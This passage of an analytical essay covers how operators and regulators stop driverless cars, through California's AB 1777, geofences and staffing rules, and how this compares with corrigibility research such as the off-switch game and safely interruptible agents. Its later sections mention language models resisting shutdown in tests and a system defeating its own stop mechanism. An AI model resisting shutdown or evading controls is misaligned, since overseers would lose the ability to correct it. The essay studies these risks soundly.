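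Staged stops reduce the harm from a mistaken order. An operator could divide 500 cars into groups of 50 and send the order to one group every two minutes. If staff noticed a mistake before the second group received the order, only 50 cars would have stopped. The last group would keep driving for 18 minutes after the first order, which is acceptable for a minor fault. But if the cars are failing to detect pedestrians, the operator should stop them all immediately. Even then, each car should leave the traffic lane if it can do so safely.

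If the connection fails, the central server cannot tell the cars to stop in stages. Each car would need its own instructions in advance, such as how long to keep driving and which roads to leave first.

Giving each region its own server limits how many cars one failure can affect. If five independent servers each handled 100 of the 500 cars, losing one would leave 400 running, and crews could concentrate on a single part of the city. But the servers must be independent in practice. If all five use the same mobile network or receive the same faulty update on the same night, they may fail together. The operator should update one region first and watch how its cars behave before updating the others.

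Local fallback, in which each car can reach a safe place by itself, reduces the danger most because it works even when the servers fail. It would not protect against a fault in the car's own software, which is when a central switch is most useful. An operator therefore needs both, and the switch should send an explicit order to stop that the car can distinguish from a lost connection. A car that received the order would stop as soon as it safely could, while one that had only lost contact could continue to the next exit.

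## California's first-responder law and other rules that require vehicles to be interruptible

California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, after the trouble with driverless cars at fire scenes in San Francisco. Since 1 July 2026, the law has required companies that run driverless cars to give emergency officials a way to stop or move the cars. Its main text is section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces.

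The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then wrote regulations that make these duties permit conditions and add others. It adopted the final version on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The regulations are in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial service. The table separates the law's requirements from those in the regulations.

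| Subject | What the statute requires | What the regulations add |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency hotline | A remote operator answers within 30 seconds | The company certifies this when it applies for a permit |
| Voice link in the car | An official at the car reaches an operator within 30 seconds | The company explains the link in its plan for first responders |
| Remote intervention | The operator can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs | Remote assistants can also stop the car in its path and keep it stopped |
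| Manual override | Police and firefighters get access if the car has an override | The company reviews its training at least once a year |
| Emergency geofence | The company tells its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | The area stays closed for as long as the official specifies |
| Notice of noncompliance | The company passes a police notice to the DMV within 72 hours | The limit is 24 hours if the officer marks the notice as urgent |

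The remote stop is the most useful addition. California now requires one of any company that uses remote assistants. The car can still reject a path that looks dangerous, but a person must be able to stop it remotely. When Senator Markey questioned seven companies, only Motional clearly described a remote stop.

The DMV's announcement lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" among the requirements, but the statute requires this access only for cars that have such a system. A Zoox, which has no steering wheel, can comply even though no firefighter could drive it away. The statute gives access to "law enforcement and firefighters" but doesn't mention ambulance crews, who were the ones blocked in Austin. Ambulance crews can still use the hotline.

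Neither layer sets a deadline for releasing the controls, so a delay like the one in Dallas would not break the 30-second rule.

### Notices without fines

Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance, which carries no fine, when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752* (Public.Law), the notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. Critics complained that AB 1777 did not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one, according to Land Line, a trucking publication.

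The final regulations partly address this. The DMV can demand video and sensor data about the incident, and a company that breaks the reporting rules risks its permit. But after a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to a company employee, and the DMV relies on the company to pass it on, which is odd given that Cruise failed to tell the DMV that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

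In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that even a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company". He thought keeping score might be enough to change a company's behaviour, and that what happens next matters more than whether the notice carries a fine.

The DMV controls companies mainly through their permits. It can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, keep its cars off certain types of road, or require a person in each car. It must normally give 30 days' notice, but can act at once if a company has misrepresented the safety of its driving system or if the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it could finish investigating. The company can request a hearing, but an immediate restriction stays in force in the meantime.

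AB 1777 also bars the DMV from renewing, reinstating or approving an expansion of a permit unless the company certifies that it fully complies with the hotline, voice-link and override rules. However, a permit for commercial service has no expiry date, so a company that does not expand its territory never has to renew it. The condition therefore matters most for companies that want to expand, and it relies on their own certification.

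### An emergency geofence, step by step

Suppose a gas main breaks at a junction and the fire commander wants the surrounding blocks clear. The commander radios a dispatcher, who sends each robotaxi company in the city a message giving a location and a duration. Each company has two minutes to tell its cars to leave or stay away.

In two minutes, a car travelling at 25 mph covers about 0.8 miles, so one that was several blocks away could reach the junction before its company had to send anything.

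The company first has to decide whether the message is genuine. AB 1777 allows dispatchers, police officers and other first responders to send one by any "commonly available" means of communication, and does not specify how the company should check the sender. A prankster who could forge a message might clear a district of robotaxis, but a slow identity check would use up the two minutes. This is best solved before an emergency. Once an official gives notice that they want to use geofences, the company has 30 business days to provide whatever the official needs, which could include a login or a changing code. An agency that has not given notice may have no working channel in an emergency.

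The company might then close the wrong area. The law lets an official identify the location by street address, junction or coordinates. If the dispatcher gives only an address, someone at the company may have to guess how many blocks around it to close. Confusing Oak Street with Oak Avenue would clear a quiet road and leave cars driving into the fire scene. Showing the dispatcher the proposed boundary on a map would catch many of these mistakes and take only a few seconds.

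Cars already inside the boundary are harder to direct. The robotaxis that blocked emergency vehicles in Austin and Dallas were both partway through turning around, and an order to leave could cause more cars to try to turn around in front of a fire engine. Others might have to drive past hoses to get out. The commander may prefer to tell these cars to stay where they are or to leave by a particular side. AB 1777 requires remote operators to be able to intervene in individual cars, but a fire crew with six robotaxis in its way would have to deal with them one at a time.

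Finally, the order may not reach a car that has lost its connection. The regulations require a backup communications network and a description of what the car does if the connection fails, but they do not require any particular response. One company's cars might pull over while another's continue into the closed area.

The legal deadline covers only the company's order to its fleet. In its announcement, the DMV goes further and says that cars inside the zone "must exit" and no others may enter, and that it may restrict or suspend the company's permit if they do. The final regulation is worded more mildly than an earlier draft, in which California DMV (2025) proposed to prohibit driverless cars in the area until the agency that closed it allowed them back. Under the final rule, the closure ends at the stated time unless an official extends it. If a busy commander forgot about the geofence,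 the final rule could let robotaxis back into a live emergency, which is more dangerous than keeping them out for too long, as the draft would have done. Companies should therefore ask the agency before they reopen an area.

### The first five months

Nobody appears to have published how quickly companies have answered the hotline since July, or the number of geofences that officials have sent. The public evidence comes mostly from incidents.

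California's first-responder law had been in force for three days when Waymos jammed the streets around San Francisco's fireworks show. Within a week, NHTSA had warned robotaxi companies to stop blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers on Highway 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which police vehicles hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries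 or collisions.

The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Although the order covered only California, Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway service in California.

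This measure was much narrower than China's nationwide freeze on new permits after the Wuhan outage. It removed the cars from the roads where the DMV saw a danger and left the rest of the service running. But the DMV found that earlier fixes and restrictions had failed to keep Waymos out of construction zones. An order to the whole fleet also could not have helped the officers on Highway 280, who needed one car to stay behind them.

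The DMV's new data may not show much about blocked streets. Companies must report every "vehicle immobilization" each quarter, and the first full quarter after the DMV adopted the rules was July to September. The term covers only a car that stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. Almost none of the stoppages in San Francisco's blackout would have counted, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

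### Germany, Britain and the United Nations

German law deals more directly with who has the final say. Sections 1d to 1f of the Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, require every vehicle that drives without a human driver to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres but does not have to watch it constantly.

If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must first enter a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor can also suggest a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must not perform it if doing so would endanger anyone.

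Under German law, the supervisor or a passenger can deactivate the vehicle at any time, and it must then reach a minimal risk condition. It must do the same if its radio link fails or an intruder gains access to the link. The law defines this condition more strictly than J3016 does, as a standstill in the safest place possible with the hazard lights on. These rules let people stop the vehicle but not steer it into danger. They would not prevent a mistake like the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

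Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on later regulations. It provides for licensed operators who must detect and respond to problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. The Act leaves the required response times and staffing levels to the regulations. It also extends existing police powers to stop vehicles so that they cover self-driving ones. The government set a target of the second half of 2027 for putting the full system in place.

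UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping with a driver in the seat, so it does not apply to robotaxis. The driver can take over by steering or braking. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Even a driver in the seat does not have complete control, because the system may weaken or suppress driver input that it detects is about to cause a collision.

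In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for a wider range of automated driving systems and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. The draft relies on audits of how a company manages safety, a documented argument that its system is safe, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use.

### Federal bills and the argument over staffing

The United States has no federal equivalent of AB 1777. Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, introduced in July 2026, would create standard procedures for companies whose vehicles encounter emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures, according to Maxwell (2026) in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*. San Francisco's leaders supported the bill, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*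 (2026). National procedures would help responders, who now must learn a different plan for each company.

Senator Markey was also preparing a bill after his inquiry into remote assistance workers. His questions to the companies suggest the bill might cover the workers' licences and locations, connection delays and how often the cars need help.

California has already gone further with Senate Bill 1246. Damon Conklin, a lobbyist for the state's cities, argued in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) that existing law did not require companies to send anyone when their cars crashed or blocked a road. From 2028, the new law allows local fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

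Most of the obstructions described so far would fall below that threshold, including the ones that officers cleared in Austin and Dallas within four minutes. The 40-minute ambulance delay in the 2025 blackout might have qualified for the penalty. The penalty may encourage companies to hire more roadside crews, but it starts far too late to help a fire engine responding to a call.

The most contested part of the bill was its staffing ratio. The bill originally called for one remote worker for every three vehicles, and for technicians to reach an incident within 10 minutes. Amendments changed these requirements to one worker for every five vehicles and arrival within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time, according to California Legislature records.

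*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, published by the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected to the bill's original version. It argued that a fixed ratio treats remote drivers and remote assistants alike, though their jobs are very different, and doesn't account for how often the cars need help. It also objected to a 10-minute deadline that doesn't account for distance or traffic, and recommended that the state see how AB 1777 worked before adding to it.

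The objection to a ratio is partly right. At one worker for every five vehicles, a fleet of 3,000 would need 600 workers, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. Waymo had about 70 on duty for a fleet of that size in February 2026. The ratio would help in a surge, though, and would have provided about 166 workers for the 829 Waymos in the San Francisco blackout, easily enough for the surge in the earlier example. But software that reduced the number of requests could have prevented that backlog with far fewer staff.

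A rule based on performance would therefore be cheaper, such as a limit on how long a car may wait for an answer while blocking traffic. An earlier version of SB 1246 came close to this, since according to CalMatters it required enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that might happen at once. But to set a sensible time limit, regulators need to know how long answers take and how many requests the cars make, which the companies refused to tell Markey. Companies that want regulators to judge them by performance should have to disclose it, at least to the regulators.

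California's new rules require companies to tell the DMV how they decide how many remote agents to have available, and to report the average and maximum communication delay between a car and an agent. Waymo gave Senator Markey only median delays. The rules don't require the DMV to publish this information.

Companies also resist local control because following different rules in each city would be costly, and Waymo already operates in 15 cities. They have a point about procedures, but the case for local enforcement is stronger because city officials see which fire stations the cars block. San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder has called for more local power, but state agencies still hold most of it, KQED reported. SB 1246 is a reasonable compromise because it combines statewide standards with local penalties.

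### Testing whether people can intervene

A response time is easy to check, but a duty to intervene safely is harder to test because a remote worker can answer promptly and then send the car over a fire hose. The hotline's call log shows whether someone answered within 30 seconds, and the 53-minute hold during San Francisco's blackout would clearly have broken that limit.

A company can also meet a response-time target overall while failing in a major emergency. If technicians must arrive within 20 minutes 90% of the time, a company with 1,000 incidents a year could be late to 100 of them and still comply. Those 100 could include every car that needed retrieving in a blackout like San Francisco's. Regulators should set a separate target for major emergencies.

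Unannounced drills would test more of the steps between a request and the car's response. A firefighter could stand beside a robotaxi, ask for it to move and time how long it takes to clear the lane. Some drills should include a bad instruction, such as a request to drive across a hose, to see whether the remote worker or the car refuses. If a regulator ran 59 drills at random and all succeeded, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 20 would fail under similar conditions.

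Conditions in a disaster would be different, however, so regulators would also need to simulate a surge and practise with the phone network switched off. They could perhaps simulate the surge by sending test requests to the remote centre while real agents are on duty. The DMV's rules require companies to describe how they test their emergency plans, and suggest simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a scenario. The rules do not require companies to include the city or reach any particular score.

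An audit can examine what a drill misses, such as whether agents have the right training, whether managers investigate mistakes and whether staff follow the written procedures. Waymo had the certification firm TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme. The audit is better evidence than Waymo's own assurances, because an outside specialist can look at training records and tools that the public cannot see.

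But TÜV SÜD was working for Waymo, and good procedures do not guarantee good results. A trained agent can still give a wrong answer, and requests can still pile up. An audit would be more convincing if the regulator chose the auditor, the auditor tested the system under heavy load, and the public could see how many interventions failed.

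## How far the evidence carries over to more general AI systems

The laws on driverless cars assume that a person who can reach the controls will use them well and that the vehicle will not work against that person. Corrigibility researchers have examined both assumptions, mostly with mathematical models of one machine and one human. These models help separate lessons specific to cars from those that apply to any machine people may need to stop.

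### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to produce whatever the human values, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

If the human always chooses well, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than acting without it. The human allows good actions and blocks bad ones, so the robot loses nothing by asking when the action is good and avoids doing harm when it is bad. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

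An example with invented numbers shows how much the human's judgement matters. Suppose an AI's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and -20 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI acts without asking, the average value is 0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asks a human with perfect judgement, who allows the action only when it is good, the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

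If the human gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, the good action goes ahead in only 80% of the cases where it should, which adds 5.6, and the bad action goes ahead in 20% of the cases where it shouldn't, which subtracts 1.2. Asking therefore yields 4.4. With an error rate of *e*, it yields 7 - 13*e*, which falls below 1 once the human errs more than about 46% of the time.

| Machine's estimate that the action is good | Human error rate | Value of acting alone | Value of asking |
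|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 1 | 7 |
| 70% | 20% | 1 | 4.4 |
| 70% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0% | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 7.4 |

The last row is the most worrying. A machine that puts the chance of a good outcome at 95% expects 8.5 from acting and 7.4 from asking the same human, so it doesn't ask. If the true chance is still 70%, acting gets it 1 on average, when asking would have averaged 4.4. Its overconfidence gives it the least reason to ask when it most needs correction, even though nothing in its goal is hostile to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use.

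In their own model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, so errors do less harm than they would at a fixed rate of 20%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* extends the game to other patterns of error. A fixed rate may suit remote assistance better, since a confusing question can lead an assistant to answer wrongly even when the stakes are high, as may have happened with the school bus in Austin.

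Delay also makes asking less valuable. With the 20% human, asking is worth 3.4 more than acting before any delay is counted. If each minute of waiting reduces that advantage by 1, asking becomes worse than acting after 3.4 minutes. In the earlier example of San Francisco's blackout queue, the wait reached 4.3 minutes. Overloaded staff can therefore make it better for a machine to act without asking, even if their answers are as accurate as ever.

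*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* identifies three assumptions behind the original result: one concerns cost, and the others are that the human is rational and that the game lasts only one round. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider framework, in which a machine learns what a human wants by observing the human's behavior. Over many rounds, a machine that accepts being off also gives up later chances to learn and act.

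### What other models require of the human

Researchers have used driverless cars to argue that some people should not be able to switch an AI system off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a car taking a toddler to preschool alone to give the child a big red off button. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls a system corrigible if it defers to people with legitimate authority, and submissive if it follows anyone's instructions. Robotaxi companies face the same problem of deciding whose instructions to follow when a stranger at the window claims to be a police officer.

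Milli and colleagues compared a robot that always obeys with one that infers what the human wants from the orders it has received. If the second robot's model is right, it does at least as well as the first. It does better if the human sometimes gives bad orders, but only by sometimes disobeying.

The result depends heavily on the robot's model of what the human cares about. In simulations, a robot whose model left out something important to the human disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant factors erred towards obedience but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot follows every order while checking whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the model is probably missing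 something and the robot should keep obeying.

Milli and colleagues did not apply this to robotaxis, but the fit is close. Software that penalises collisions but not blocking an ambulance omits something people care about. A car running it could reject a correct instruction to move and still do well by its own measure.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where some machines are programmed with the wrong values. A risky action is worth either +2 or -50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is always worth 1. In one machine out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine value the -50 outcome at +54. The faulty machines take the risky action whatever the human advises, so 5% of all runs lose 50, which pulls the average below zero. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because a faulty machine has no incentive to follow it.

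If engineers instead hard-code the shutdown so that it doesn't depend on the machine's judgement, the human can recommend the safe action and shut down any machine that takes the risky one, which raises the average to 0.9. Carey argues that designers are more likely to get one small, verified shutdown module right than an entire model of human values. But the protection disappears if the machine can get around the module. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) similarly recommends shutdown mechanisms that bypass an agent's reasoning.

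Many robotaxi controls are weak by Carey's standard because they work only through the driving software. A separate stop circuit would be more robust, but the car would still need working software to stop anywhere better than its current lane.

Interruptions can also teach unintended behavior to a machine that keeps learning while in use. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying them in from outside. When it rains, a human shuts the robot down and brings it in, and it earns nothing. After enough rain, the robot learns to stay indoors.

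Their remedy is to make the robot learn as though nobody will interrupt it again. They proved that one common learning method, Q-learning, already does this, and that another, Sarsa, does so after a small change. The proof requires that the robot be free to explore, so it has to ignore some presses of the button early in its training. Under one of their schedules, a press would work 90% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 99% after 10,000. Ignoring some presses may be acceptable in a simulation, but not when a car is rolling towards a fire hose.

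A robotaxi company could create a similar bias by rewarding its software for requesting help less often, which might teach a car not to ask when it should. There is no public evidence that any company has done this.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give three conditions for safe shutdown. Obedience means the system shuts down when told to. Vigilance means the human gives the order whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping, given what the human knows. Caution means stopping does no harm on average. They prove that a system meeting all three will not leave the human worse off on average.

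Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance, caution and obedience help to sort the incidents, although they did not study robotaxis. The wrong answer in Austin was a failure of human vigilance, because the car did what the human's reply allowed. The Cruise car pulled over too soon for anyone to be vigilant. The stop in Wuhan was a failure of caution. The cars that ignored firefighters' hand signals failed to obey, probably because the software did not recognise the order. Better staff training would address the Austin failure but do little for the other three.

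Even an attentive human may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code to delete some files. The code is written for either an old or a new operating system. Only the human knows which system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which one the code is for.

| Computer | Old-system code | New-system code |
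|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | -5 |
| New system | -1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, a human with the old system should refuse, because the code might crash the computer, and a human with the new system should agree. The average payoff is then (-1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to (3 - 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The best policy is therefore to act without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational.

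Giving the human more information does not always fix this, and Garber and colleagues found cases where it made the machine defer less. However, deferring is always safe if the machine can pass on everything it has observed. Cruise's car fell far short of this after the San Francisco crash, when it sent remote staff a three-second clip of the collision.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* separates the choice to defer from the machine's calculation of benefit. The machine scores its options separately on deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that doing the task better can never make up for a failure to defer. In the example above, such a machine would ask even when it was 95% sure.

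The machine would also ask a human who was wrong 60% of the time, for an average loss of 0.8. The paper proves that a system can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa. To guarantee a benefit, it has to assume a vigilant human and a harmless off state, as Carey and Everitt do. Because the machine in its single-decision model waits whenever it can, a fleet built this way would send every decision to its overseers.

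The table sets out what each model needs from people and from the machine.

| Work | What the human must do | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Choose roughly in line with her own interests | The machine is suitably unsure, and asking is free |
| Milli and colleagues | Know what she wants, and make large mistakes less often than small ones | The machine's model includes everything she cares about |
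| Carey | Order a shutdown when the machine goes wrong | The shutdown module works and the machine cannot avoid it |
| Orseau and Armstrong | Set the right reward; her judgement in interrupting can be poor | Designers have specified who may interrupt, and how |
| Carey and Everitt | Order a shutdown whenever carrying on looks worse | The machine obeys, and stopping is harmless |
| Garber and colleagues | Choose perfectly from incomplete information | Asking is free, and both sides share a goal |
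| *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* | Be vigilant, if the system is to do good as well as defer | Stopping is harmless |

Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving AI systems the goal of shutting themselves down. A system able to break out of a test enclosure would then do so and press its own shutdown button, which would warn developers before they built anything more dangerous. The paper's informal theorem holds only if developers then stop building stronger systems. Cruise's leaders had a clear warning the morning after one of their cars dragged a pedestrian, but they kept the fleet running.

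### Approval queues for software agents

Software agents are AI programs that carry out tasks by writing code, running commands and using other programs. Many ask a person to approve risky steps. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models this arrangement. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or checks. The human cannot override an action the agent takes without asking, so safety depends on whether the agent asks. Ordinary remote assistance for robotaxis is similar, because the staff see only the cars that request help.

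Human attention is limited in an office just as it is in a remote assistance centre. Suppose one person oversees 20 AI agents, each of which asks for approval six times an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering the 120 requests takes the whole hour, so one more agent or a few harder questions would make the queue grow.

The person will probably respond by reading less carefully. In the off-switch example, raising the error rate from 5% to 20% cuts the value of asking from 6.35 to 4.4. Adding approval steps without adding reviewers can therefore make oversight worse.

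Requests can also arrive together, as they did when San Francisco's traffic lights lost power. If a company runs 500 copies of one agent and a shared login service fails, all 500 may ask for instructions within the same minute. None of the formal models above includes a queue of waiting requests. The remedies Waymo described, such as telling every car about the blackout and handling the most urgent requests first, should work for software too.

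### A database migration with no safe stop

A software agent that stops partway through a job can do as much harm as a car that stops in a traffic lane. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's million customer records from an old database to a new one. It copies 10,000 records a minute and deletes each original as it goes. After an hour, someone notices that the agent is garbling postal addresses and stops it.

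The new database now holds 600,000 damaged records, and the old one holds 400,000 good ones. The shop's website fails for most customers if it uses the old database, and for the rest if it uses the new one. If the agent locked some records while working on them, other programs may be unable to use them. Letting the agent finish would put all the records in one database again, but all one million addresses might then be wrong.

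The agent obeyed at once, but the stop left the shop in trouble because nobody had planned for it. A better design would copy the records without deleting any, and keep the website on the old database until someone had checked the new one. The agent would also work in batches of 1,000, which take six seconds each. On receiving a stop order, it would finish or undo its current batch, release its locks and halt, much as a robotaxi pulls over.

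A robotaxi can pull over to the kerb, but some effects of an AI agent's actions can't be reversed after it stops. If the agent had emailed customers about their new accounts or charged their cards, restoring the database would not have undone that. Orseau and Armstrong left open the related problem of how to make an agent prepare its work for an interruption it knows is coming, so that stopping does as little damage as possible.

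In other ways software is easier to stop than a car, because traffic keeps moving around a car that has stopped. An agent drafting a report can halt mid-sentence without harming anyone. Engineers can save a program's state and resume it later, or rehearse a migration on a copy of the database.

### Europe's rule on safe stops

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a safe state. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a system's output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This check is similar to having a second reader, who might have caught the wrong answer in Austin.

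These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will not directly govern robotaxis, because the Act leaves motor vehicles mainly to separate approval rules. Many software agents will fall outside it too. The Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their intended use, so being able to destroy a database does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

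The phrase "safe state" is the most valuable part of the rule, but also the hardest to apply because the Act does not define it. Driverless cars have posed this problem for years. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) question safety designs that rely on slowing or stopping in uncertain situations, though they accept that this reduces the immediate risk of a crash. Carey and Everitt raise the same concern about a system that runs an electricity network, because simply switching it off may be dangerous. They suggest that a good shutdown should hand control back responsibly.

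Providers could make the rule testable by stating, for each kind of task, what the safe state is and how long the system takes to reach it. For the migration, the safe state would be the last complete batch with no records locked, and the system would reach it within six seconds. Article 14 sets no time limit.

### Where cars and software agents differ

Software agents can act much faster than cars. A program that makes 100 changes a second completes 500 in the five seconds a person might take to answer a request. Human approval can still work if the program has to wait for it, but a person who watches and intervenes will often be too late.

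AI agents are also easier to copy than robotaxis. Waymo has to buy and equip each new car, while a company can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes. Stopping one copy leaves the others running, and Carey and Everitt warn that shutdown may achieve little if a system has already passed its work to other agents. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether a group of individually corrigible agents is also corrigible as a group.

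A car can harm people only by where it goes and where it stops. An agent with access to email, payments and code can do many more kinds of damage, and an overseer may not recognise the harmful step. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that actions that are harmless individually may be harmful in a sequence of thousands or millions. An agent may also have access to the permissions and logs its overseers rely on.

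Robotaxis and more general AI systems differ most in their incentives to resist human control. Some language models have resisted shutdown or worked around restrictions in tests, while no robotaxi is known to have done so. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a system that treats its goal as settled has a reason to avoid human override, because it expects override only to interfere with that goal.

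Thorstad is more optimistic because a request to shut down gives the system information. A dog would rather eat what it has found on the pavement, but drops it when its owner says so. Similarly, a system that aims to do what people want should treat an urgent request as a sign that continuing may be disastrous. Thorstad also warns that some ways of preventing resistance to shutdown have serious drawbacks. One method trains an agent to have no preference about how long it runs, which removes a motive to resist shutdown. But the agent then picks at random between a short run and a long one, even if the long one would achieve far more.

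Thorstad's optimism depends on the system caring about human wishes and judging them accurately, and Carey's example of a sign error shows that either could fail. Robotaxis cannot help settle this disagreement.

### The dispute over the comparison

There is a strong case that we can learn almost nothing about corrigibility from robotaxis. *The Law of Stop* (2026) holds that AI differs from ordinary engineered systems because it can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. By that standard, today's robotaxis are ordinary engineered systems. Their operators have run into long telephone queues and dropped radio links, problems that ambulance services already knew about. Even a million prompt stops by cars with no reason to refuse would not be evidence of how a system with a reason to refuse would behave.

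A good record with robotaxis could mislead people about more general systems. Suppose random faults make a stop order fail once in 10,000 attempts, a rate most people would consider excellent for a car. A capable system with a reason to keep running could look for the conditions under which the order fails and create them, so the order might fail every time it mattered.

This argument is right about willingness, but correction also depends on the human operator and the communication channel. Suppose a person notices a problem 90% of the time, gives the right order in 95% of those cases, and the order arrives in time in 90% of the cases where it is right. Even if the machine always complies, only about 77% of problems are corrected. Raising that figure requires improvements other than greater willingness, such as better staffing and faster channels.

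A system's willingness to defer to people may also depend partly on how quickly and accurately they respond. In the off-switch game, human mistakes and slow answers reduce what a machine gains by asking. Waymo's engineers made a similar trade-off after the blackout, when they planned to let a car that gets no reply at a dark traffic light proceed based on its own assessment. The engineers made that choice for the car, whereas a more general agent might make it itself.

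*The Law of Stop* also gives a reason to study robotaxis, though it doesn't mention them in this connection. Because designers cannot guarantee a stop from inside an AI system, it recommends limiting the system's permissions and using outside controls that work without its cooperation. Robotaxi regulators have tried several such controls, including permit suspensions, freeway bans and limits on fleet size. Cruise's permits could be suspended without relying on the cars to comply, but the suspension took 22 days, partly because the company's account had left out what its car did.

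Failures probably carry over better than successes. If people struggle to stop a machine that has no reason to resist, they should expect at least as much trouble stopping one that does, provided the same obstacle, such as an overloaded reviewer, is present in both cases. Obstacles specific to street driving, such as firefighters who don't carry phones, may not carry over.

This reply is an inference, because Hadfield-Menell et al. and Milli et al. use driverless cars only as illustrations and did not test their models against a real fleet. Robotaxi companies could make such a test possible by publishing how often remote agents answer wrongly, how long the answers take, and how often a stopped car causes harm. Those figures correspond to the human error rate, the penalty for waiting, and the value of the off state, which most of the models assume.
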